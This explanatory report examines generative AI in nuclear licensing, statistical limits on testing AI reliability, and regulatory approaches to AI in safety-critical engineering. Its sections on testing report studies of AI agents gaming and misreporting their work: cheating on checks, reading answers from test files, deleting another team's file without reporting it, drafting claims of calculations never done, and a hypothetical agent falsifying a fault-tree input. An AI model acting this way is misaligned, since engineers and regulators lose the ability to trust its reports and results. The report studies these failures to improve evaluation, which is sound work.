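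The older studies are still a useful guide to what can go wrong, but a company that wants current figures will need to run its own test, preferably on material no model has seen. Wu and colleagues have released their dataset, so future models may train on it, and Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend unpublished or newly built cases for this reason. A plant operator could take a finished HAZOP that never left the site, give the model only the drawings and the description, and have engineers compare the model's analysis with the original. They should count wrong entries, generic entries, missed hazards and misjudged risks separately, since a model can improve on one and get worse on another.

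## What has AI in nuclear licensing promised and shown?

US suppliers, national laboratories and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) say AI is speeding up nuclear licensing or soon could. They have published far less about how often its output is wrong or how long people spend checking and correcting it.

### Why the industry wants help

Nuclear operators have good reason to try AI. To raise a reactor's permitted power, an operator must write a licence amendment request, often more than 150 pages long, that agrees with about 10,000 pages of technical specifications and related documents. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications for Regulatory Knowledge*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) note that nobody can know all of that material thoroughly.

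New designs cost much more to license. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) reports that licensing cost the small-reactor company NuScale $500 million and took seven years, as of around 2020. Dave and his collaborators also analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95 per cent of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants involved no blocking issue. If that is right, much of the delay comes from passing information back and forth, which software might speed up.

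Deadlines and a shortage of staff also create pressure. A presidential order in May 2025 required the NRC to set limits of 12 or 18 months for its reviews. By that July, two national laboratories had made deals on AI for licensing, according to Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025). Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of the AI supplier Atomic Canyon, told Axios in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that he saw no way for the industry to reach its goals without generative AI.

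The best technical argument for using AI is consistency. Different people write a safety report over months or years, but a value such as the reactor's rated power has to be the same throughout. Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara explain in *From Data to Evidence*, another Idaho paper, that any discrepancy prompts a formal question from the NRC and delays approval. A computer can compare every mention of a value in minutes. Documents written by people do contain such mistakes. Mapes and colleagues found that the safety report for the Farley plant in Alabama refers readers to a table for a pressure that isn't there. A fair test would therefore compare AI drafts with the documents people actually produce, including their errors.

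### A 208-page draft in a day

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the New York company Everstar, had converted one kind of safety document into another. DOE has its own safety process for experimental reactors, but a developer who later wants to sell the design commercially needs an NRC licence, which requires the material in a different form.

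The team gave Gordian three documents written by experts: a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, a safety analysis for the Idaho laboratory's site, and another for a microreactor test project. The tool could also search federal regulations and the NRC's public document database. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), experts then wrote "skill modules", sets of instructions for each drafting stage. The modules specified what each section had to contain and how it related to the NRC's rules. They also required the tool to check its own work and make only statements it could cite.

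Gordian then retrieved passages and used them to write its text. It produced a 208-page document corresponding to chapter 5 of an NRC application in about a day. DOE says a team would normally need four to six weeks.

An expert reviewed the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. DOE praised the draft's quality and rigour, and the tool's ability to identify gaps in its own information. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the reviewer considered the draft "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first version of an engineering document, and its authors expect to revise it.

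The spokesperson also said that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. For the fuel tank, the operating range might end at 85 per cent full and the safety limit might be 98. A draft that gave 98 as the top of the operating range would let staff fill the tank to its safety limit. Requiring the tool to cite everything would not prevent this mistake, because the number would be in the source and the citation would lead to the right page. Such mistakes are hard to reconcile with DOE's statement that the tool's design ensures output that is "computed and verified, not inferred".

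The draft was also incomplete, which the spokesperson fairly attributed to the incomplete preliminary analysis behind it and not to the tool. But the applicant still has to do the missing analysis, and that may take longer than the writing.

The demonstration therefore tested conversion. Engineers had already analysed the hazards, and Gordian reorganised their work. That is a useful task and, like copying a HAZOP into a new template, a fairly easy one to check. The result says little about whether an AI tool could write the original analysis. Nor is it clear how much time the tool saved, because several of the necessary figures are missing:

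| Question | What DOE and Everstar have disclosed |
|---|---|
| How long did the tool take? | About one day |
| How long would people take? | Four to six weeks, for a team of unstated size |
| How many people reviewed the draft? | DOE mentions one expert; Everstar refers to "expert reviewers" |
| How many errors did they find? | No figure |
| How long did review and correction take? | No figure |
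| How long did experts spend on the skill modules? | No figure |

Nobody appears to have published the missing figures since. DOE said in March that the team was developing a way to score Gordian's performance, and in April it described plans for a tool to record and resolve discrepancies. It also plans a pilot using approved safety analyses from willing companies. That would be a better test than one using a generic reactor, because those companies would know what the finished documents should contain.

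### What happened with real plant documents

Idaho National Laboratory, which also took part in the Gordian demonstration, has published much more detailed results of its own. Mapes and colleagues had one LLM extract 450 facts from a request to increase Farley's power by 1.7 per cent and turn them into questions. Other models answered the questions, and a separate LLM scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the fact.

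| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval by word matching | Retrieval by Atomic Canyon's Fermi-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiVA, the laboratory's model, based on GPT-4o | 58.7 | 52.7 | 46.3 |
| Phi-3.5, with extra training on NRC documents | 49.4 | 49.8 | 43.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 32.9 | 43.9 | 41.3 |

Simply repeating the question scored 5. Retrieval helped the weakest model but made the strongest one worse, possibly because of irrelevant passages. The search returned the wrong document in some of the researchers' other trials, and even a slight change of wording could affect what it found.

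The researchers also asked five systems for the design pressure of the containment, the structure that holds in steam and radioactive material after an accident, at six plants or units. One OpenAI system, o3-mini-high with a "deep research" mode that takes about eight minutes per question, got all six right. The others each got two or four. But when the researchers added "in psig", a unit of pressure, to the question about the Braidwood plant, o3-mini-high got it wrong. Six questions are too few to establish much, because a system that is wrong a fifth of the time would still get all six right about once in four attempts.

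The drafting trial revealed a more serious problem. AiVA had to write a section on Farley's control rod drives, which move the rods that regulate the reaction, using the sections other plants had written about theirs. An expert found the wording mostly acceptable and the main points covered. But the draft gave one coolant temperature as 554.2°F instead of 541.1°F, and it stated that updated loads were within the allowable limits, although nobody had calculated them.

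That sentence was presumably true in the requests the model had seen, because engineers at those plants had done the calculations. The model reproduced the conclusion without the work behind it. The text looks the same either way, so a reviewer has to ask to see the calculation. Even when the model could retrieve Farley's own documents, it still claimed that a review had taken place, gave another wrong temperature and cited the wrong edition of the design code.

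Mapes and colleagues measured how closely each whole draft request resembled the real one, on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 1. Giving the models earlier requests as examples raised the average from about 0.24 to 0.37, while retrieval made no significant difference. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is coarse, and it can miss a wrong plant-specific number. The text-similarity scores in Lee and colleagues' HAZOP test have the same weakness.

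These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better at finding a pressure in a long document. It is less clear that they would stop reporting work that nobody has done. A company could easily test this by asking a model to write a section without giving it the supporting calculations.

### Making the evidence the authority

Mandelli and colleagues propose that "the evidence chain", rather than the LLM, should be the authority for what a draft states. In their system, the model only puts facts from the applicant's documents into words. Each retrieved passage carries a record of its document, page and section, so a reviewer can trace a sentence to its source. Where the passages don't cover a required topic, the model must insert a visible marker that the information is not available. The system also flags sentences that bear little resemblance to any passage,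 and values that differ between sections.

They tried this on a safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University, using about 140 documents. Six of the report's 53 sections concerned systems the reactor does not have. The model drafted the other 47 in about 90 minutes and inserted 201 gap markers across 28 of them. The system also found three conflicting values. One was the reactor's rated power, for which one source gave a limit that predated a licence amendment.

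Mandelli and colleagues regard the 201 markers as a success, since a human author might have hidden the same gaps in fluent prose. The markers partly solve the problem that reviewers have nothing to alert them when something is missing. However, they depend on the NRC's list of required topics, so a hazard that is neither on the list nor mentioned in any of the documents gets no marker.

The first draft also contained four critical factual errors and six unsupported claims about systems the reactor does not have. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium when the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The search had returned general NRC guidance for other types of reactor, so the false statement had a real source. Checking that sentences resemble their sources would probably not catch this error, because the true and false versions differ by only a word. The evidence chain lets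 a reviewer see where a statement came from, but somebody still has to decide whether that source applies to this reactor.

The team found the errors in a review after the run. It adjusted the instructions, redrafted nine sections and reported that no unsupported claims remained. It resolved the three conflicting values within one working day, but did not report how many hours the whole review took. This pilot is still more informative than the Gordian demonstration, because Mandelli and colleagues counted the errors and explained their causes.

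### The regulator's own tools

The NRC delivered SimplifAI, its first internal AI tool, in 2025. Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, describes how the agency uses it for requests to raise a reactor's power, which involve about 120 technical areas. Staff work with prepared prompts and selected documents. One version helps project managers summarise an application and check that it contains the required elements. Another compares a request with earlier ones and with the NRC's past questions. Reviewers are still testing this version on current applications.

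Nakanishi, a branch chief at the NRC, says that the tool must always assist people and that the agency will not take shortcuts in selecting its documents. He describes the project managers' version as useful for routine, administrative tasks. One of those tasks is sorting the sections of an application into three bins under the NRC's graded approach, which matches the depth of a review to what is at stake. This is less routine than it sounds, because a section in the wrong bin could get too little scrutiny, and a reviewer who starts from the tool's table might never look at it closely enough to notice the mistake.

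In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The agency has certainly become faster. According to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, reviews took 18 months instead of the planned 21 for Kairos Power's Hermes 1 test reactor, 10 instead of 14 for Hermes 2, and 18 instead of 27 for TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming.

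But the NRC approved Hermes 1 in December 2023 and Hermes 2 in November 2024, before it had SimplifAI. AI could have helped with Kemmerer, though the NRC had already cut six months from that schedule by August 2025, when it was adjusting its timetables to the president's deadlines. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) also credits the agency with reducing review times without making its evaluations less diligent. Sall may well be right about particular steps, but the published review times can't show how much of the reduction came from AI rather than from new deadlines, better procedures and simpler applications. Showing that would require the NRC to publish the hours its staff spend on comparable reviews with and without the tool.

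The speed of reviews also depends on staffing. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the NRC had implemented none of nine priority recommendations from the previous year. GAO highlighted the licensing of advanced reactors, for which the agency needs enough knowledgeable staff. If AI lets companies submit applications faster than the NRC can hire reviewers, the backlog will move from the applicants to the regulator.

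### NIVA and the limits on its use

Reactor operators are also adopting AI to search their own industry's records. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), developed with three industry organisations and available through them to all US reactors. IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered some form of AI that year and that most had accepted.

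World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA's two parts. One answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports. The other finds past events at other plants that resemble a current problem. Both give citations that staff can check. IEEE Spectrum stressed that NIVA reports to people and has no role in plant operations, and Lauderdale expects people to keep making operating decisions for a very long time.

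These limits are sensible, but they don't show how accurate the answers are. Companies tried the assistants for six months before the launch. Austin (2026) presented the pilot to an NRC symposium in March in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, and warned that all the screenshots showed "unverified output". His slides cover governance, uses and milestones but give no accuracy figures. NEI Magazine says earlier testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but also gives no figures.

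The Idaho results are a reason to ask for evidence of how well NIVA performs. NIVA's search relies on Atomic Canyon's Fermi models, and in Mapes and colleagues' test, all three LLMs scored lower with Fermi-1024 than with simple word matching. The test shows that training a search model on millions of nuclear documents is not enough to make the answers good. It doesn't show that NIVA is poor, because NIVA may use a better version of Fermi in a better system.

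According to NEI Magazine, a third NIVA assistant, for troubleshooting equipment, will suggest possible causes of a fault and guide staff through complex technical questions, again with citations for them to check before they act. Atomic Canyon plans a restricted pilot first. The pilot should record which causes the assistant fails to suggest, since staff can't find those by checking citations.

### Counting the time saved

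Some of the claimed savings are very large. Everstar (2026) wants to cut the work of licensing, designing, building and running reactors "by an order of magnitude". DOE cites a study by its own reactor innovation centre that found AI could cut both drafting and review times by up to 50 per cent. Dave reports a "current result" of $28 million and 15 months for a system in which AI agents handle exchanges between the applicant and the NRC. He also reports savings of 65 per cent in time and up to 77 per cent in labour. A cut from seven years to 15 months would save 82 per cent of the time, so his figures presumably use different baselines. No applicant has yet obtained a licence this way, so the figures are best read as projections.

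Some of the people making these claims have a financial interest in them. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, AI Now Institute, 2025) warns that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms they want to power their data centres, which may create conflicts of interest. This is a good reason to ask for measurements, though it doesn't make the claims false.

A fair measurement would count all the work, in hours, until the document is good enough to submit. Suppose that three people would take five weeks to write a 208-page document, or 600 hours. An AI tool drafts it in a day, with ten factual claims on each page. Checking a claim against its source takes five minutes and correcting a wrong one takes half an hour. Experts spent 200 hours writing the tool's instructions, which they may be able to reuse. These numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on:

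| Hours of work | 10% of claims wrong, instructions shared by five documents | 10% wrong, instructions used once | 30% wrong, instructions shared by five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| Checking | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| Correcting | 104 | 104 | 312 |
| Total | 317 | 477 | 525 |
| Saved, out of 600 | 283 | 123 | 75 |

Comparing one day with five working weeks suggests a saving of 96 per cent. In these examples the saving is between 13 and 47 per cent, which could still be worthwhile. DOE and Everstar have not published the error rate or the time spent on checking, which matter far more than the tool's speed.

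For the comparison to be fair, the 600 hours estimated for people must also include the time they spend checking one another's work. Whose hours they are also matters, since a tool that saves junior engineers' time but requires more from a few senior experts could make the shortage of experts worse.

The count should continue after submission, because the operator is accountable to the NRC for every statement and has to answer its questions. In the simplest test, a company would have comparable sections written with and without the tool, and reviewers who don't know which is which would count the remaining errors. The company should repeat the test after several months of normal use, since reviewers may check less carefully as they come to rely on the tool.

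## How much testing would show that an AI tool is reliable enough?

A company can test an AI tool by giving it cases with known answers and counting its errors. If the tool makes none in 300 cases, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. That may be enough for work that people can check easily, but showing a much lower rate takes more cases than anyone could check. Hazard analysis is even harder to test, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare with the tool's output.

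### What a run without errors supports

If the tool gets each case wrong with probability p, and the cases are independent, it will get n cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor tool can do this by luck, so statisticians set the upper limit on p at the error rate for which it would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) traces this rule to statistical papers from 1934 and 1983.

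| Cases in a row without an error | Error rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below 9.5% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 3 million | Below one in a million |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. If the tool makes a single error during the test, the company needs about 475 cases, not 300, to support a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

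Whether a 1 per cent error rate is good enough depends on the size of the job. In a HAZOP with 400 rows, a tool with that rate would get four rows wrong on average and would have a 1.8 per cent chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of getting them all right. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing the worksheet without an error, the tool would need an error rate of about one in 7,800 rows. Showing that it had achieved this rate would take about 23,400 consecutive correct rows, or 59 worksheets. The four models in the HAZOP test described earlier got most of their scenarios wrong, so they would probably make a mistake within the first few rows.

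The count covers only the rows the tool wrote, so it doesn't show what the tool left out. A tool could write 400 correct rows for the fuel tank and still omit the sensor that the gauge and the trip share.

### Why very high reliability is out of reach

The most demanding requirements would take an impractical number of test cases to verify. A safety function at SIL 4, the highest grade, must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 demands without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at this level, while another part acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

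The classic account of the problem is Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), which considers requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for aircraft systems. On their analysis, if an observer with no prior opinion about a program sees it run for some time without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for the same time again before it first fails. The observer would therefore have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that it had an even chance of running for another billion.

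An observer with good reasons for confidence could start from a stronger position. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who needs a million hours of reliable operation and can test for only a thousand must already believe in the million before testing, because the test adds almost nothing to that confidence.

A supplier's past success is only limited evidence that its next project will succeed. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that it will succeed next time. After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. This applies only if the next project resembles the earlier ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

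Computers have since become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment, and whatever decides which results are correct, can be trusted. LLMs raise the same problem. A company could generate three million HAZOP rows cheaply, but at five minutes a row, engineers would need 250,000 hours, or roughly 150 working years, to check them.

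Littlewood and Strigini say the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. People sometimes cite them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they reject that reading. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out testing an AI tool for a modest requirement. If a draft can have an error rate of 1 per cent because engineers will check every row against the drawings, running 300 good test cases is feasible.

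### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule depends on four assumptions that are hard to meet with LLMs: the trials are independent, the cases resemble those in real use, the model and the prompt stay the same, and someone has a trustworthy answer for each case.

Rows in one worksheet are rarely independent, because a single misunderstanding can make many of them wrong. If a model mistakes the level gauge for a pressure gauge, for example, ten rows may be wrong. When errors come in groups of ten, 300 rows count as only about 30 independent trials, and a test with no errors supports the claim that the error rate is below 9.5 per cent, rather than below 1 per cent.

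AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also copy bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Some agents cheated to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A company that assigns one agent to each part of a plant and lets them share a log should therefore count the whole exercise as one trial.

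Test cases may also differ from real work in ways that seem trivial. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. For an LLM, that environment includes the user's wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that many models coped well with failed tools and changed data formats but did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. A test in which one specialist writes all the prompts may not predict how well the tool performs when twenty engineers write their own.

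Suppliers often replace models, and engineers adjust the prompt after each error. Littlewood and Strigini's data on conventional software suggest that such corrections improve reliability slowly. In one system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold, because testing finds common faults early and rare ones remain. A correction can also introduce a new fault that only a new round of tests would reveal. Strictly, then, testing must start again after every change to the model or the prompt. A company could rerun a fixed set of cases after each change, but once engineers have adjusted the prompt to suit those cases, the company will need new ones to estimate the error rate.

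Reference answers can be wrong as well. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer service test in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they left those tasks out, the models' accuracy rose significantly, because the faulty answers had caused correct work to be marked wrong. Marking wrong work as correct is more dangerous in safety work. If the people marking the test miss half of the tool's errors, 300 cases with no errors found support only the claim that its error rate is below 2 per cent.

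### How consistent AI agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service tasks and on web research tasks involving files and calculations. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts, and averaged the scores over the tasks. A model scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five.

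Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability, which also covers robustness and the quality of the models' confidence estimates, improved only slightly. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists accuracy of 62.8 per cent and consistency of 0.61 on one set of tasks, and 79.5 per cent and 0.84 on the other. These consistency figures also reflect whether the model took similar steps and used similar resources each time.

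The 3/n rule still holds despite this variation, because it concerns the average attempt. But the variation makes a successful demonstration poor evidence of reliability, even for the plant in the demonstration. A model with an 80 per cent chance of finding the shared sensor on each attempt will almost always find it at least once in five attempts, but will find it in all five only 33 per cent of the time. If a supplier shows only the best of five runs, an engineer who will run the tool once cannot tell how likely it is to succeed.

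The tasks were not engineering tasks, and newer models have replaced those tested, but the method is easy to copy. A company can describe the same tank to its tool in five different wordings and see which hazards appear in some answers but not others.

### When a pass is not a success

An agent can also pass a test by using information that it would not have in real use. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". In a HAZOP test, for example, the finished worksheet might be in a folder that the agent can search.

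Cheating can distort test results badly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. Telling models not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent when the instructions were strictest, but it made four models cheat more often. A result from one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave with another.

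Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat as agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers 25 scenarios. Agents cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures of 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

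Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is still 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one. The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance, so the tracker is useful for ruling out some models, but a company cannot use it to estimate how often a model would cheat on a fault tree.

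Suppose an engineer asks an agent to revise the tank's design until the expected overflow frequency is below once in 5,000 years. The agent could cheat on the fault tree by leaving the design alone and entering a lower failure rate for the gauge. An automated check that compares the final figure with the target would pass the result.

Testers cannot rely on an agent to say whether it cheated. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model it examined for cheating attempted it, and that the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half of the time. It found no clear relation between cheating and capability, so waiting for stronger models may not help. Testers should keep the answers out of the agent's reach and examine a sample of its steps as well as its results.

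### Letting the tool abstain

In selective acceptance, the company accepts the tool's output only if some score, such as the tool's stated confidence, is above a threshold, and sends the other cases to an engineer. Coverage is the share of cases in which the company accepts the output, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

Suppose engineers check 1,000 HAZOP entries and find that 600 are above the threshold, and that six of those are wrong. Coverage is 60 per cent and the observed selective risk is 1 per cent. If the company fixed the threshold in advance, the result supports a true risk below about 2 per cent. If it tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best, the observed risk is probably too low. Tan describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that allows for this by choosing the threshold so that, with a stated probability, selective risk stays below a target.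 Tan would also require a minimum coverage, because a tool that abstains from everything makes no errors but saves no work.

The guarantee holds only for a fixed set-up and for new cases drawn from the same population as the checked ones. It applies to accepted cases on average, so all the remaining errors could be in the rows about overflow. The method suits tasks that recur in large numbers, such as classifying components on similar diagrams, but not the first HAZOP of a new kind of plant, because there is no population of checked cases to draw on.

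The score is also useful only if it separates good entries from bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues measured this separately from calibration, which in their usage means that stated confidence matches the success rate. A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence in every entry is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the engineer choose what to check. Recent models were better calibrated than older ones. In customer service tasks, their scores had also generally become better at separating successes from failures. The scores had not generally improved in this way in the research tasks, which are more open-ended and closer to hazard analysis, and some of the newest models did worse there.

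Agreement between several models cannot replace a tested score, because models make many of the same errors. A score threshold also cannot catch a hazard that the tool left out, because there is no entry to score.

### Testing without an answer key

All these methods need known answers. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that safety analysis cannot supply them and that better measurement will not change this. The severity of a failure depends on where it happens. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of someone with dementia. Experts also legitimately disagree, and five engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. Nobody can confirm before a system enters service that an analysis has found every way the system could cause harm.

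The point about context is the easiest to answer, because a tester can specify the setting, such as a clinic or a home, and ask for a rating there. Wu and colleagues did something similar for driving, and the engineers who reviewed the reference ratings mostly agreed. Context therefore multiplies the number of cases a test needs, but testers can still establish an answer for each one.

Disagreement among engineers is a smaller obstacle to testing than their different fault trees suggest. One engineer may group the causes of an overflow by component and another by stage of filling, yet both trees can contain the same combinations of faults. A test can compare those combinations and ignore the layout. Engineers will still disagree about some things, especially which events are credible. They can also agree and be wrong, as people were about overfills before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield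 fuel depot.

Incompleteness is the serious barrier. A test can show that a list lacks a hazard, but no test can show that it lacks none.

Past accidents are one source of partial answer keys, which can still be valuable. A company could give a tool the design of a plant as it stood before an accident and check whether the tool lists the causes investigators later found. Famous accidents are unsuitable because the model was probably trained on the reports. Records of less famous ones are hard to obtain because, as Siddique notes, companies mostly keep them private over concerns about liability and intellectual property. A company can use its own unpublished incidents and near misses, although a single site may have too few for a firm conclusion.

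Engineers can also plant hazards in a sound design, for example by connecting the tank's trip to the same sensor as the gauge, and see whether the tool detects them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses the same idea to measure cheating. It builds detectable opportunities to cheat into computing tasks, so that a program can reliably record which agents take them. If a tool finds all of 60 independent planted hazards, the 3/n rule supports a miss rate below 5 per cent for hazards of that kind.

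Engineers can plant only hazards they can imagine, and the hazards that matter most may be ones nobody has imagined. A good score is therefore limited evidence of completeness, while a bad score is much stronger evidence against it. A tool that misses 15 of the 60 planted hazards should not be the final check on whether a HAZOP is complete. Planted hazards also allow a fair comparison, because a team of engineers can analyse the same altered designs without the tool.

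### What engineers learn from the analysis

Alexander objects that hazard analysis is valuable for what engineers learn from it, and this objection would hold even if a complete answer key existed. He also doubts some of the results, such as the overall probability at the top of a fault tree. For the tank, discovering the shared sensor was far more useful than the calculated overflow frequency, which turned out to be far too low.

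If he is right, a tool could match the experts' worksheet in every row while the engineers who approved it understood the plant less well, and none of the tests described so far would detect that loss.

But documents matter too. The people who build and maintain the trip may never meet the analysts, and a wrong figure in a requirement can stop the trip from working, however much the analysts learned. Working without AI doesn't guarantee insight either, since a team can copy last year's HAZOP and learn nothing. Tests of documents are therefore still useful, although the objection shows that they are insufficient.

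It also overlooks that researchers can measure learning by testing the engineers. They could randomly assign teams to write a HAZOP themselves or to correct an AI draft. A month later, they could show each team a proposed change, such as removing the gauge's sensor for repair, and count how many engineers realise that the trip would also stop working. If Alexander's claim is right, the teams that wrote their own HAZOP should do better.

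For companies that do use generative AI, Alexander recommends monitoring the type and frequency of errors in live use, since something that worked in a prototype may prove unviable. Companies can also add these results to those of the original test. If an engineer at a site thoroughly checked 50 randomly chosen rows a month, from many different worksheets, the site would have 600 checked rows after a year. If all were correct, they would be evidence that the error rate was below 0.5 per cent, provided the model and the prompt had not changed.

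## What do regulators ask of the people who oversee AI?

Regulators control AI in safety-critical work in four main ways. They ban it from some tasks, make a qualified person responsible for its output, demand evidence in proportion to the risk, or require that people can override it. Most regulatory texts written specifically for AI are still drafts or advice. The rules that bind companies are mostly older and don't mention AI, but they apply even when an LLM writes a document.

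### Bans on critical uses

The most explicit ban comes from medicines regulators. Companies that make medicines for the EU have to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors judge their factories against the EU's guidelines. In July 2025 regulators proposed an annex on AI to these guidelines, *Annex 22*. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates.

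Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or LLMs in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these applications, it accepts only models that don't learn during use (static) and always give the same output for the same input (deterministic). A camera system that sorts vials into "accept" and "reject" could qualify. Because the draft excludes LLMs by name, setting an LLM's temperature to zero would not make it acceptable.

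Determinism is useful for testing, but it doesn't make a model correct. Drapeau (2026) explains in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that test results are useful only while the system in use remains close enough to the one tested. But he also points out that drug companies already control processes that vary, such as tests on living cells, so variation alone is a weak reason for a ban. He thinks LLMs are harder to control because, besides varying, they have training data that a company may be unable to inspect, confidence scores that don't reflect accuracy, and updates that the supplier decides on.

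Cybersecurity agencies give similar advice for industrial plants. In December 2025 the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment, such as the pump controller on the fuel tank. In this guidance, which has no legal force, the agencies advise that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such settings.

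Both texts are easy to apply to an LLM that stops the pump. It is less clear how they apply to an LLM that writes the trip's requirements a year earlier, even though an error in those requirements could disable the trip. An engineer has to approve the requirements, so a company could argue that the model made no decision and had no direct impact. The strength of that argument depends on how carefully the engineer checked them.

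### The industry's objection and EMA's second thoughts

The draft annex drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). One of the most detailed came from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), which wants regulators to allow LLMs in critical applications if the company has evaluated them rigorously and justified their use based on the risk. ISPE objects that the draft classifies every application as either "critical" or "non-critical", although risk is a matter of degree, and that it never defines "direct impact". A cautious company might therefore treat almost everything as critical.

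The complaint about definitions is well founded. Suppose an LLM writes a cleaning procedure for a mixing vessel and makes the rinse too short, so that residue from one medicine could contaminate the next. The effect on the patient would be serious, but a reviewer and an operator would handle the procedure first, and the regulators' draft doesn't settle whether that makes the effect indirect.

ISPE's suggestions for measuring LLMs are less convincing. They include scoring output for relevance and coherence. A hallucinated safeguard can be relevant to the question and consistent with the rest of the text, so those scores would not show whether the safeguard exists.

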